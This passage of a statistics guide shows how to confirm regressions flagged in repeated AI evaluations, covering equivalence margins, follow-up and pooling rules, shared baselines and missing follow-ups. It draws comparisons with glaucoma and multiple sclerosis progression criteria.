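| 1 point | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| 2 points | 64% | 5% | 31% |

If the evaluator reported only whether there was a flag, the last two columns would merge, and a version that is 2 points worse would appear safe 36% of the time instead of 5%.

A result from a larger suite can meet the first two conditions at once. With 4,000 prompts, a measured drop of 1 point has an interval from 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the version is worse, but by less than the margin. The evaluator should decide in advance whether such a result counts as a flag. For a safety suite, the evaluator should probably at least record it, because small regressions in successive versions can add up to a large one.

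Singh compiled 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. About 71% were inconclusive at a margin of 2 points, meaning the data showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence. Many of the tests were small, and the collection is not a representative sample of compressed models. He also audited 16 public claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged. None had a numerical margin stated in advance.

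His formula for the number of prompts required is ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)², where p is the flip rate and m is the margin. For the running example it gives 1,546 prompts, which is also the number needed for 80% power to flag a 2-point regression. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the requirement to about 6,200. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, so more prompts are needed if the new version is slightly worse.

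Singh appears to be mistaken in saying that these numbers give 80% power for a two-sided equivalence test, which must rule out both a large drop and a large gain. When the true difference is zero, each half of the test succeeds 80% of the time, but both succeed only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power for the full test would take about 39% more items. An evaluator who only needs to rule out a drop can use the formula as it stands.

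### Choosing the margin

The margin is a judgement about harm, so it cannot be derived from statistics. *NOLLI* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, compared each model's scores in the two languages and found a statistically significant gap for four models. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the paper's 10-point margin, so it called the scores practically equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but in the running example it would allow 100 more failures per 1,000 prompts.

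Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting the smallest margin their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computation, calculates this margin as the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors at the 5% level. If the running example had shown a drop of 0.5 points, the smallest supported margin would be 2.1 points, and readers could compare it with their own margins.

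A bound of this kind can rule out larger effects, but it does not establish that a system is unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses such bounds only to rule out larger effects and calls a result inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful. In one replication, the estimated effect was 0.08 standard deviations, but the data could not exclude effects of up to 0.43. An evaluator who chose a margin after seeing that result could make almost any system pass.

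### AgentAssay's rule

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies three verdicts to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The software runs an agent repeatedly on a test scenario. To check whether the agent meets a required pass rate, it compares that rate with an interval estimate of the agent's pass rate. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the agent kept passing 90% of the time, it would need about 200 trials to get a passing verdict.

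He uses a different rule for regressions. He declares a regression if the p-value is below the chosen false alarm rate and the measured drop is at least as large as the margin. He declares no regression if the p-value is above that rate and the test had enough planned power. Every other result is inconclusive. The rule is meant to avoid alarms about tiny but detectable drops, but it mishandles the margin in both directions.

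First, Bhardwaj's rule misses at least half of the regressions that are exactly as large as the margin, as the 2-point threshold did at the start of the running example, and adding prompts does not help. He claims that the rule reaches whatever power the evaluator planned for. In his proof, he acknowledges that the measured drop reaches the margin only about half the time in this case. Both conditions therefore cannot hold together more than about half the time, yet he concludes that they do so 90% of the time if the evaluator planned for 90% power.

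Second, the rule bases a verdict of no regression on a non-significant result and doesn't check that the interval lies below the margin. For example, 2,141 prompts give 90% planned power to detect a 2-point regression. With that sample, a measured drop of 1.1 points is just short of significance, so the rule declares no regression even though the 90% interval extends to 2.2 points. If the flip rate were 30% instead of the planned 10%, the interval for the same drop would extend to 3.0 points, and the verdict would still be no regression. Extra noise makes this verdict easier to obtain because significance is harder to reach.

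The rule can also fail to produce that verdict when the data support it. With 4,000 prompts, a measured drop of 1 point is significant but smaller than the 2-point margin, so the rule classifies it as inconclusive, even though the interval of 0.2 to 1.8 points excludes a 2-point regression.

For a version that is 2 points worse, tested on 2,141 prompts, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Regression | No regression | Inconclusive |
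|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Interval against zero and the margin | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The remedy is to raise preliminary flags by testing the drop against zero, and to use the margin for planning the number of prompts and ruling out a regression. To show that a drop exceeds the margin, an evaluator can require the whole interval to lie above it. With 1,000 prompts, that would take a measured drop of more than 3.6 points, which is too strict for a preliminary flag.

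The experiments in *AgentAssay* do not test the regression rule, because every agent's pass rate stayed at 100%. In the headline result, comparing "behavioural fingerprints" had 86% detection power, while pass-or-fail testing had none. That result refers to shifts in features such as answer length and the pattern of steps, and there was no drop in pass rate for pass-or-fail testing to detect. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

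### Changes that the overall score hides

All of these rules test the overall score, which can stay steady or rise while a system gets worse on some prompts. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such changes with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index is the change divided by the standard error of the difference, and a change is considered reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below -1.96.

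He applied it to individual questions. Two pairs of models, Llama 3 and 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and 3, answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but these small increases were the net result of much larger gains and losses on individual questions.

| Share of all 2,000 questions | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
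|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The losses also differed by subject. The newer Llama did worse in physics and the newer Qwen did worse in law, although both improved overall. Similarly, a safety suite's total score could stay stable while a model becomes more willing to help with one kind of harmful request and less willing to help with another. Setting a separate threshold for each category would expose this but also produce more false alarms.

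For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with ordinary single-shot scoring, in which each version answers once at temperature zero. Single-shot scoring missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions (42%). Of the 329 questions it flagged, 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. The abstract gives the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but the paper's counts put that share at about 5%. A list of flipped prompts from a single run is therefore a rough guide to which prompts have changed. McNemar's test still works on such data because it allows for random flips in both directions.

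The word "reliable" also needs some caution. Cacioli used a single noise estimate for all questions in a pair of versions. Over half of those questions had almost no noise, because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong, and this pulled the estimate down. For Llama, a shift of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. But if a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly and nothing changes, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli reports that letting the noise vary with difficulty produced even more changes that counted as reliable, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The paper also gives conflicting totals for the changed Llama questions, 426 in one place and 591 in another.

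To check whether chance could explain the changes, he shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes each time. For Llama, the real counts of improvements and deteriorations both exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, improvements narrowly exceeded it, but the 254 deteriorations were below the 95th percentile of 299, so chance could account for them.

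Cacioli also warns about regression toward the middle. The newer version mostly did better on questions the older version usually got wrong, and worse on those it usually got right. Some of this is inevitable, because a score of zero or ten out of ten can only move in one direction. He argues that this effect cannot explain why the two model families got worse in different subjects. The study covers only two pairs of compressed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at one temperature. Its questions also test knowledge, so the amount of hidden change in a safety suite could be quite different.

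## Comparing the rules for confirming a flag

In the running example, a one-sided 5% test on 1,000 prompts detects a 2-point regression 64% of the time, but it flags one in twenty unchanged systems. The evaluator uses a confirmation rule to decide which flags to treat as regressions. The table compares five simple rules, all built on the test that Kübler and colleagues propose for a single comparison. In each test, both versions answer 1,000 new prompts, which gives a standard error of 1 point.

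| Rule | False alarm rate | Power against 2 points | Power against 4 points | Average tests, unchanged system | Average tests, system 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| One test at 0.25% | 0.25% | 21% | 88% | 1 | 1 |
| Flag at 5%, then a follow-up at 5% | 0.25% | 41% | 98% | 1.05 | 1.64 |
| Two tests, always pooled, at 0.25% | 0.25% | 51% | Over 99% | 2 | 2 |
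| Any two of three tests at 5% | 0.7% | 70% | Over 99% | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The follow-up rule confirms a flag only if two tests both cross the threshold. If the tests are independent, this happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% when nothing has changed, and 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% when there is a real 2-point regression.

An evaluator could also reach a false alarm rate of 0.25% with one test by raising the threshold from 1.6 points to 2.8. A true drop of 2 points is then 0.8 standard errors below the threshold, and the power to detect it falls to 21%. The follow-up rule has nearly twice that power and needs only 5% more testing on unchanged systems.

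Pooling means running both tests every time and averaging the two drops. The standard error of the average is 1/√2 = 0.71 points, so the 0.25% threshold is 2.807 × 0.71 = 1.98 points. A true drop of 2 points is just above that, which gives a power of 51%.

Requiring any two of three tests to flag a regression gives a false alarm rate of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% and a power of 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 + 0.64³ = 70%. The evaluator needs the third test only when the first two give different results. The power is higher than under the other rules partly because this rule allows almost three times as many false alarms. Always pooling three tests would give a power of 85% at the same false alarm rate.

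All the rules except the single strict test have at least 98% power against a 4-point regression. The choice between them matters mainly for regressions about the size of the margin.

### Why pooling detects more and follow-up on demand costs less

Pooling averages the two drops, whereas the follow-up rule checks only whether each drop is large enough. Suppose the first test shows a drop of 3.0 points and the second a drop of 1.2. The average is 2.1 points, so pooling confirms the regression. The follow-up rule does not, because the second drop is below 1.6 points, and a larger first drop would not change that. Two drops of 1.7 points, however, pass the follow-up rule but fail the pooled test. When the regression is real, the first kind of disagreement is more common than the second, so pooling has higher power at the same false alarm rate.

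Pooling requires a second test every round. Over 52 weekly rounds on a system that never changes, that comes to 104 tests, compared with about 55 for the follow-up rule.

An evaluator can get most of the power of pooling two tests, while running fewer tests, by doing the follow-up only after a flag and then judging the average of the two drops. If the first test flags 5% of unchanged systems, the average drop has to exceed 1.92 points to keep the overall false alarm rate at 0.25%. This rule catches 47% of 2-point regressions, compared with 41% when the follow-up has to confirm the drop on its own, and uses no more tests. Loosening the first threshold to 20% raises the detection rate to about 50%. That is almost the same as always running both tests and pooling them, but an unchanged system needs an average of 1.2 tests instead of 2.

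Averaging a flagged result with its follow-up requires a stricter threshold than usual, because the first result was flagged for showing a large drop. An ordinary 5% test on the average will confirm 40% of false flags, compared with 5% for the same test on the follow-up alone. This raises the overall false alarm rate to 2%, eight times the intended 0.25%.

Some evaluators will want to run a second follow-up when the first doesn't confirm a flag. If either follow-up can confirm it, the false alarm rate rises from 0.25% to 0.49% and the power rises from 41% to 56%. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff if the evaluator chose the rule in advance. Rerunning a flagged version until one result falls below the threshold is much worse, because a real 2-point regression will produce at least one such result in three reruns 74% of the time.

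### Following up at once or waiting for the next round

The rules so far assume an immediate follow-up test. Many evaluators who test on a schedule would find it simpler to wait and see whether the next round also raises a flag. Waiting avoids the extra test but delays detection.

Let p be the power of one test, and suppose that a regression persists from its first round onward. If one flag is enough to confirm it, the mean wait is 1/p rounds. With an immediate follow-up test, both tests must flag the regression in the same round, so the mean wait is 1/p² rounds. If the rule requires flags in two consecutive rounds, the mean wait is (1 + p)/p² rounds, because a round without a flag resets the count.

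| True regression | One flag | Flag and immediate follow-up | Flags in two consecutive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.9 rounds | 15 rounds | 19 rounds |
| 2 points | 1.6 rounds | 2.5 rounds | 4.0 rounds |
| 4 points | 1.0 rounds | 1.0 rounds | 2.0 rounds |

These are averages, and some regressions last much longer. After four rounds, the immediate follow-up has confirmed 88% of 2-point regressions, and the consecutive rule has confirmed 70%.

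Waiting buys very little protection in return. On an unchanged system, a false confirmation occurs about once in 400 rounds with an immediate follow-up and once in 420 with two consecutive flags. A single flag gives a false alarm about every 20 rounds. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general aim of monitoring in these terms, as limiting false alarms while keeping the delay in detection short, and on that standard the immediate follow-up is clearly better. (Sequential methods, which accumulate evidence over all rounds, offer other ways to make the trade.)

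The gap matters most for large regressions. A 4-point drop is almost certain to cross the threshold in the first round and again in an immediate follow-up, yet the consecutive rule still makes the evaluator wait for a second round. That wait may be tolerable if rounds are weekly, but if they are quarterly, users spend three more months with a system that has become much worse.

Waiting for the next scheduled test does have one advantage, because an immediate follow-up may run on the same server, under the same fault, as the test that raised the flag. A sensible compromise is to run the follow-up within a day or two on different hardware.

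### Designing a better follow-up

The first test has to be small because the evaluator runs it on every version. The follow-up runs rarely, so it can be much larger. In the next table, the first test still uses 1,000 prompts and both thresholds are still 5%, so the false alarm rate stays at 0.25%.

| Prompts in the follow-up | Power of the follow-up | Overall power against 2 points | Average prompts, unchanged system |
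|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 41% | 26% | 1,025 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 41% | 1,050 |
| 2,141 | 90% | 57% | 1,107 |
| 4,000 | 99% | 63% | 1,200 |

A follow-up of about 2,140 prompts adds 16 percentage points of power and requires an average of 57 more prompts per unchanged system. Larger follow-ups add progressively less power, because no follow-up can detect a regression that the first test missed. With a first threshold of 5%, the overall power cannot exceed 64%.

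The remedy is to loosen the first threshold and tighten the second. If the first test uses a threshold of 20%, any drop above 0.84 points triggers a follow-up, and 88% of 2-point regressions trigger one. The follow-up uses a threshold of 1.25%, so the overall false alarm rate is still 0.20 × 0.0125 = 0.25%. With 2,141 prompts, the follow-up confirms 75% of the regressions that reach it, so the overall power is 0.88 × 0.75 = 66%.

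This rule catches slightly more 2-point regressions than a single 5% test, with one-twentieth of the false alarms. However, one unchanged system in five needs a follow-up, which brings the average to about 1,430 prompts per system. A single test of that size with the same false alarm rate would have a power of only 34%. The frequent follow-ups are still a burden, and any of them might not be run. An evaluator who cannot run them reliably should probably keep the stricter first threshold.

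These power figures assume that all the noise comes from individual prompts and answers. If differences between runs add noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single follow-up run of 2,141 prompts has a standard error of 1.2 points and a power of 50% at the 5% level, instead of the planned 90%. Splitting the same prompts into four runs on different servers or days would raise the power to about 76%. The number of separate runs in a follow-up can therefore matter as much as the number of prompts.

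### Why the evaluator must rerun the baseline

The false alarm rates above hold only if the two tests are independent. To save money, evaluators often store one baseline run and, after a flag, rerun only the current version on the same prompts, which makes the two tests dependent.

Any error in the stored baseline run then affects both tests. If the baseline run and the current run each contribute half of the noise in a measured drop, two drops that share the baseline run have a correlation of 0.5. On an unchanged system, the probability that both cross the 5% threshold is about 1.2%, instead of the intended 0.25%. The follow-up therefore confirms 24% of false flags when it should confirm 5%.

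Reusing the prompts also links the two tests. In the running example, the flip rate was 10%. Variation in answers contributed 4 percentage points from each version, and prompts on which the versions really differ contributed the other 2. If the second test keeps both the prompts and the stored baseline run, the tests share 6 of the 10 points, 4 from variation in the baseline's answers and 2 from the real differences.

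| What the follow-up reuses | Correlation between the drops | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25% |
| The prompts | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| The baseline run, if prompts add no noise | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| The prompts and the baseline run | 0.6 | 1.6% |

Rerunning the baseline removes most of the excess, and new prompts remove the rest. If new prompts are scarce, rerunning both versions on the old ones is an acceptable second choice. An evaluator who might lose access to the baseline, perhaps because the provider withdraws it, can store several runs while it is available. Averaging four stored runs would lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 if the prompts added no noise.

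A constant gap between runs, like the one that falsely triggered Wang's monitors, is the extreme case. Requiring two, five or ten consecutive alarms would not have prevented the false alarm, because each repeat contained the same error.

### Why the second drop is usually smaller

Luck usually makes a flagged drop larger than the true drop. In the running example, the measured drop for a real 2-point regression averages 2 points over all tests. Only measured drops above 1.645 points raise a flag, and those average 2.6 points. Follow-up results aren't selected this way, so they average 2 points again.

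| True drop | Average measured drop when flagged | Average drop in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1 point | 2.2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 2.6 | 2 |
| 4 points | 4.0 | 4 |

This effect, known as regression to the mean, is strongest when the true drop is small. The average flagged drop is 2.1 points for an unchanged system, only half a point less than for a system that is truly 2 points worse. The size of a flagged drop near the threshold is therefore a poor guide to the size of the regression.

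An evaluator should therefore not require the second drop to be as large as the first. With two tests of equal size, only 32% of flagged 2-point regressions would meet that requirement, compared with 64% under the fixed threshold. The evaluator should expect a smaller second drop from a real regression, as Kaplan did in his follow-up on self-interest.

The evaluator should use the margin rather than the flagged drop to choose the size of the follow-up, because the evaluator fixed the margin before seeing any result. Planning for 90% power against a flagged drop of 2.6 points requires about 1,270 prompts, but a follow-up of that size has only 73% power if the true drop is 2 points.

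The follow-up alone gives the best estimate of how much worse the system is, and the evaluator should report that estimate whether or not it confirms the flag. Collecting only the estimates from confirmed flags would introduce the same selection bias again. With a 1,000-prompt follow-up, those estimates would also average 2.6 points when the true drop is 2.

### How glaucoma specialists confirm a worsening

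Doctors who monitor slow diseases have used confirmation rules for decades, and some have measured the rules' error rates. Glaucoma, for example, gradually destroys parts of the visual field. Doctors track it with a machine that shows spots of light at about 50 fixed locations and records the faintest spot the patient can see at each one. The results vary considerably from visit to visit.

A widely used program called Guided Progression Analysis averages two baseline tests and compares each later test with them, location by location. It marks a location if the loss exceeds the variation seen in a reference group of stable patients. It issues an alert of "possible progression" if three or more locations are marked on two consecutive tests, and "likely progression" if the marks persist on the next test.

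Artes, O'Leary and colleagues (2014), in *Visual field progression in glaucoma*, effectively ran a null test of this program. They tested 30 patients 12 times within three months, too short a period for the disease to advance much. They shuffled the order of each patient's tests 1,000 times and counted the alerts. After ten follow-up tests, 18.5% of the shuffled series had produced a false alert of possible progression, and 2.6% a false alert of likely progression. Requiring the third test thus removed about six-sevenths of the false alerts.

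Alert rates varied widely between patients. For 11 of the 30, no ordering produced an alert of likely progression. For one patient, 80% of the orderings contained an alert of possible progression and 18% contained one of likely progression. The program takes its limits from the reference group, so they are too narrow for patients whose results fluctuate more than usual. The shared-baseline problem probably contributed too, because every follow-up in a series was compared with the same two baseline tests. Artes and colleagues caution that results may vary more over several years than over three months. An evaluator who measured the noise on one model and applied the threshold to a more erratic one would also get too many false alarms, and a confirmation rule would reduce the excess without removing it.

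That study measured only false alarms. *Improving event-based progression analysis in glaucomatous visual fields* (Rui, Montesano and colleagues, 2021) also measured how much real worsening the rules detect. The researchers tested 90 patients repeatedly within 60 days to measure the noise, then simulated visual fields that declined at realistic rates. Their own rule, applied to a single test at six months, detected about 11% of the declining fields, with a false alarm rate generally close to 5%. The standard "likely progression" rule, which needs three tests and therefore takes 18 months, detected 3.7% and raised no false alarms.

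The comparison is not entirely like for like, because the two figures come from different ways of combining the locations. Detection was also low throughout because the simulated decline was slow. But 18 months is a long wait for a rule that misses 96% of the worsening, and Rui and colleagues judge the standard program often too conservative for patients with more advanced disease. (Their lead author works for the company that makes the testing device.)

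The same label can have different meanings even within this one specialty. *Use of the structure-function relationship in detecting glaucoma progression in early glaucoma* (Hirooka, Manabe and colleagues, 2014) describes the corresponding rule for retinal scans, which labels one abnormal visit "possible loss" and two in a row "likely loss". "Likely" therefore means three tests in one examination and two in the other. An evaluator who reports a confirmed flag should state the rule along with the label.

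Studies also differ on when a confirmed worsening began. *Incidence and Risk Factors of Recurrent Visual Field Progression in Glaucoma* (Malek, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,457 eyes for an average of 12 years and found likely progression in 26.2%. It dated each event to the first of the three tests. *Clinical and ocular factors associated with visual field progression* uses the same rule but dates the event to the third test, which confirms it. With tests every six months, the two dates are a year apart. For AI systems, the date of the preliminary flag is more useful for finding the change that caused a regression, and the date of confirmation is more useful for measuring how long the rule took.

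After each event, Malek and colleagues used the first worsened test and the next one as the new baseline to look for further decline. This is convenient, but those tests were chosen only because their scores were low. In the running example, about half of the 0.6-point exaggeration in a flagged drop would come from an unluckily low score for the current version. A baseline taken from that run would be about 0.3 points too low, making the next regression harder to detect. Using fresh runs of the current version as the baseline avoids this.

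Some doctors require the second test to show a similar pattern of loss to the first, as well as a similar total. *Myopic and Glaucomatous Optic Neuropathy in Highly Myopic Eyes* (Akada, Numa and Tsujikawa, 2026) reviews glaucoma in very short-sighted patients, whose tests are especially hard to interpret. It advises doctors to look for a loss in the same direction and in a similar part of the visual field on consecutive tests. It also recommends stricter confirmation for results at single locations than for overall trends, because results at single locations fluctuate more. An evaluator could likewise check whether the new failures fall in the same categories of harmful request in both runs, and set a stricter follow-up threshold for a small category than for the whole suite.

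### How long a confirmed worsening lasts in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis trials face a different difficulty, because patients really do get better and worse. Neurologists rate disability on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. A relapse can raise the score for months before the patient recovers, so trials count only confirmed progression, usually defined as a one-point rise that is still present at a second examination three or six months later. The required rise is larger for patients who start at 0 and smaller for those who start with a high score.

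Confirmation of this kind is a poor guide to permanent decline. Healy, Engler and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis*, applied 15 definitions to 929 patients whom doctors examined every six months. Under the four definitions that used the overall disability scale, between 15.8% and 42.2% of patients had a confirmed progression. Under each definition, fewer than 51% of those patients stayed at the worse level for the rest of the study. Excluding examinations during relapses did not change this result, and a change of examiner did not explain the reversals. Requiring three consecutive visits instead of two made little difference.

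In other studies, confirmed worsening lasted more often. Sthanu and Cutter (2024), in *Application of Markov Chains to Multiple Sclerosis Clinical Trial Data*, examined a trial with 1,008 patients and found that about 30% of those with a confirmed worsening later fell back below the threshold. *Measuring Treatment Response in Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* cites an analysis of patients in the secondary progressive phase, when decline is steadier. In 66% to 88% of them, a worsening confirmed at three months was still present at twelve months. These differences are plausible because recovery is more common early in the disease and a longer study gives patients more time to improve.

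These reversals do not give a false alarm rate, because a patient may have worsened and then recovered, or a lasting loss near the threshold may have measured below it at one examination, as a real 2-point regression does in 36% of tests in the running example. Nobody knows each patient's true state, so the studies cannot separate recovery from measurement error. An unchanged version of a model cannot recover, so repeated tests of it will settle around its true score. A deployed service can recover, as a patient can, because a fault in one data centre can lower its scores for a week and then disappear.

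For a service, then, the spacing of the tests determines what a confirmation means. Two tests on the same day can show that the drop was real that day, but the evaluator needs a later test to show that it lasts. Neurologists have not settled on an interval for confirming that multiple sclerosis has progressed. In *Consensus on early detection of disease progression in patients with multiple sclerosis*, 87% of the experts wanted at least six months for progression unrelated to relapses. *Diffusion tensor imaging along the perivascular space and disease progression* also requires at least six months, while *The predictive value of serum neurofilament light chain levels beyond MRI measures* accepts confirmation at the next visit. Meca-Lallana, Berenguer-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) note in *Deciphering Multiple Sclerosis Progression* that waiting 12 or 24 months would exclude more of the temporary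 changes but could delay treatment. An evaluator can avoid that tradeoff by confirming the drop quickly, acting on it, and testing again later to see whether it lasts.

### Evidence from AI systems

No published study appears to have compared these confirmation rules on repeated evaluations of AI systems. The rates for the running example are calculations that assume independent tests and roughly normal noise. Two studies of related problems suggest how the rules might behave in practice.

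*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a method that searches one part of the data for patterns in a model's errors, such as a higher error rate on a certain type of question, and checks them on a held-out part. The study measured false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so that any remaining pattern was accidental. On a benchmark of long documents, the search found at least one false pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles, and at least one survived the check in 8.4%. A stricter search reduced these figures to 9.8% and 3.7%.

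The check on new data clearly helped, but in both versions at least one false pattern survived it in more than a third of the shuffles that had produced any. A 5% test of a single false finding would let it through one time in twenty. The survival rate may be higher here because the check was more lenient, or because the same shuffle produced several false patterns, each with its own chance of surviving. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a check on new data will cut false alarms by a factor of twenty. The reduction depends on the check's threshold and on how many results the evaluator checks.

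The other study tested a consecutive rule directly, though within single answers. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) built monitors that read a model's internal activity as it writes, to raise an alarm before the model began repeating itself until it reached the length limit. They tested rules requiring 1, 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens, setting each monitor's threshold separately for each rule so that 5% of healthy answers would trigger an alarm.

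Isolated flags no longer counted under the longer requirements, so the threshold for each token could be lower, and the monitors flagged far more of each loop. On a Mistral model, the share of tokens that the simplest monitor flagged after the start of the loop rose from 57% to 96%. But the first alarm did not come any earlier. The table shows the typical delay, in tokens, between the start of the loop and the first alarm for the three Mistral monitors.

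| Monitor | 1 token required | 16 consecutive tokens | 64 consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple monitor | 108 | 110 | 114 |
| Adapted monitor, layer 5 | 76 | 78 | 103 |
| Adapted monitor, layer 11 | 44 | 48 | 80 |

The lower threshold let the monitors flag tokens sooner, but the alarm had to wait for a full run of flags, so it came at about the same time or later overall. Requiring flags in two consecutive rounds of testing involves the same kind of wait. The two cases are only loosely similar, however, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so flagging a second token adds little independent evidence. A follow-up test on new prompts adds much more, and the evaluator can run it without waiting for the next round.

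## Handling a follow-up test that never happened

The error rates of the confirmation rules apply when every preliminary flag gets its follow-up test. In that case, testing at the 5% level both times confirms 41% of 2-point regressions and wrongly confirms a regression in 0.25% of unchanged systems. If some follow-ups never happen, both figures depend on how the evaluator counts the missing tests.

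### Why follow-ups go missing

A developer may withdraw or patch the flagged version before the evaluator can test it again. A provider may point a model name at a newer version, so a follow-up sent to that name reaches a different system. The test harness, the software that sends prompts and scores answers, may crash. The evaluator may run out of money or lose access to the model. No published study appears to count how often each of these happens to follow-up tests of AI systems.

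Some follow-ups run to the end and are still unusable. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the researchers' own harness for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The harness included padding zeros when it turned the model's errors into a score. Nothing crashed and the scores looked normal, and the researchers found the fault only by reading the code. Fixing it changed the results of 11 of 506 tests. If a follow-up has a fault like this, the flag is unresolved even though the follow-up produced a score.

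The cause of a missing test matters because it determines whether the missing follow-ups resemble the ones that ran. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- Missing completely at random: the cause has nothing to do with the system's quality, as when a data centre loses power.
- Missing at random: the cause depends only on something the evaluator has recorded. For example, an evaluator who is short of money might follow up only drops above 2.5 points. The name is confusing, because the choice is not random at all, but the evaluator can allow for it by comparing flags of similar size.
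- Missing not at random: the cause depends on whether the system really became worse, even after allowing for everything on record. A developer who notices the same problem in user complaints and patches it within hours creates this kind of gap.

### When the loss is unrelated to the regression

Suppose 20% of follow-ups in the running example go missing by chance. The first test still flags 5% of unchanged systems and 64% of systems that are 2 points worse.

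If the evaluator counts a missing follow-up as not confirmed, a flag is confirmed only if the follow-up takes place and crosses the threshold. The false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.2%, and the power is 0.64 × 0.80 × 0.64 = 33%. This slightly reduces false alarms but misses a fifth of the regressions that the rule would have confirmed if every follow-up had taken place.

If the evaluator counts a missing follow-up as confirmed, the false alarm rate is 0.05 × (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20) = 1.2%, and the power is 0.64 × (0.80 × 0.64 + 0.20) = 45%. Power is higher than with complete data because some real regressions that a follow-up would have missed are counted as confirmed. But false alarms are almost five times as common as with complete data, and five-sixths of them occur when the follow-up is missing.

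### When the regression causes the loss

Suppose developers quickly patch many of the versions that really are worse, so half of the follow-ups for real regressions never happen. For unchanged systems, the share is still 20%. Counting missing follow-ups as not confirmed now gives a power of 0.64 × 0.50 × 0.64 = 20%, half the power with complete data. The false alarm rate stays at 0.2%, so an evaluator who checks only false alarms will not notice the loss of power. Counting missing follow-ups as confirmed gives a power of 52%.

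The table shows where each system ends up if the evaluator keeps the missing cases apart.

| Outcome | Unchanged system | 2 points worse, 20% missing | 2 points worse, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preliminary flag | 95% | 36% | 36% |
| Confirmed | 0.2% | 33% | 20% |
| Unconfirmed | 3.8% | 18% | 12% |
| Unresolved | 1.0% | 13% | 32% |

In the last column, flagged regressions most often stay unresolved. A missing follow-up is also evidence that the regression is real, because it is 2.5 times as likely for a real regression (50%) as for a false flag (20%).

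How much that evidence is worth depends on how common regressions are. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons with 100 worse versions, the 5% test flags 64 of the worse versions and 45 unchanged ones, so 59% of flags mark real regressions before any follow-up.

| State of the flag | Really worse | Unchanged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 20 | 2 | 92% |
| Unresolved | 32 | 9 | 78% |
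| Unconfirmed | 12 | 34 | 25% |

In this example, an unresolved flag's probability of being real is much closer to a confirmed flag's than to an unconfirmed flag's. If only 10 of the 1,000 versions were worse, 11% of all flags and 24% of unresolved flags would be real. Knowing that the follow-up test was missing would still roughly double the probability that a flag was real, but most unresolved flags would be false.

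A missing follow-up can also suggest that a flag was false. An evaluator with little time may skip the follow-up when the new failures look like scoring mistakes. If 50% of false flags and 20% of real ones had no follow-up, only 36% of unresolved flags would be real, compared with 59% of all flags.

An evaluator can't measure these loss rates directly, because that would require knowing which flags were real. Comparing the size of the first drop between flags with and without a follow-up hardly helps. In the patching example, the average flagged drop would be about 2.5 points when the follow-up is missing and 2.3 when it is not, and detecting that difference would take hundreds of flags. It is more useful to record why each follow-up is missing, with the date of any patch and the developer's stated reason for it.

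### Why a patched version cannot settle the flag

When a developer has patched the flagged version, testing the patched version is not a substitute for retesting the flagged one, because it compares the baseline with a third system. The patched version could score as well as the baseline either because the patch fixed a regression or because the flagged version was never worse.

If a patch always removes a regression and never causes one, a good score from the patched version doesn't change the probability that the flag was real, which stays at 59% in the example with 100 real regressions. If patches work only half the time, a patched version that raises no flag lowers the probability to 49%. A follow-up test of the flagged version itself that failed to reproduce the drop would lower it to 35%. Evaluators rarely know how often patches work, so they can't reliably use the patched version's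 result to judge whether the flagged version had regressed.

A low score from the patched version is just as ambiguous, because the patch may have failed or introduced a new fault. The score should be treated as a preliminary flag on the patched version and get its own follow-up test.

Recording a good result from a patched version as "unconfirmed" also makes the rule's flags look less reliable than they are. If the evaluator records every missing follow-up in the patching example this way, only 20% of flags appear confirmed, although complete testing would have confirmed 40%. The evaluator may then conclude that the first threshold is too loose and raise it, which would let more regressions through.

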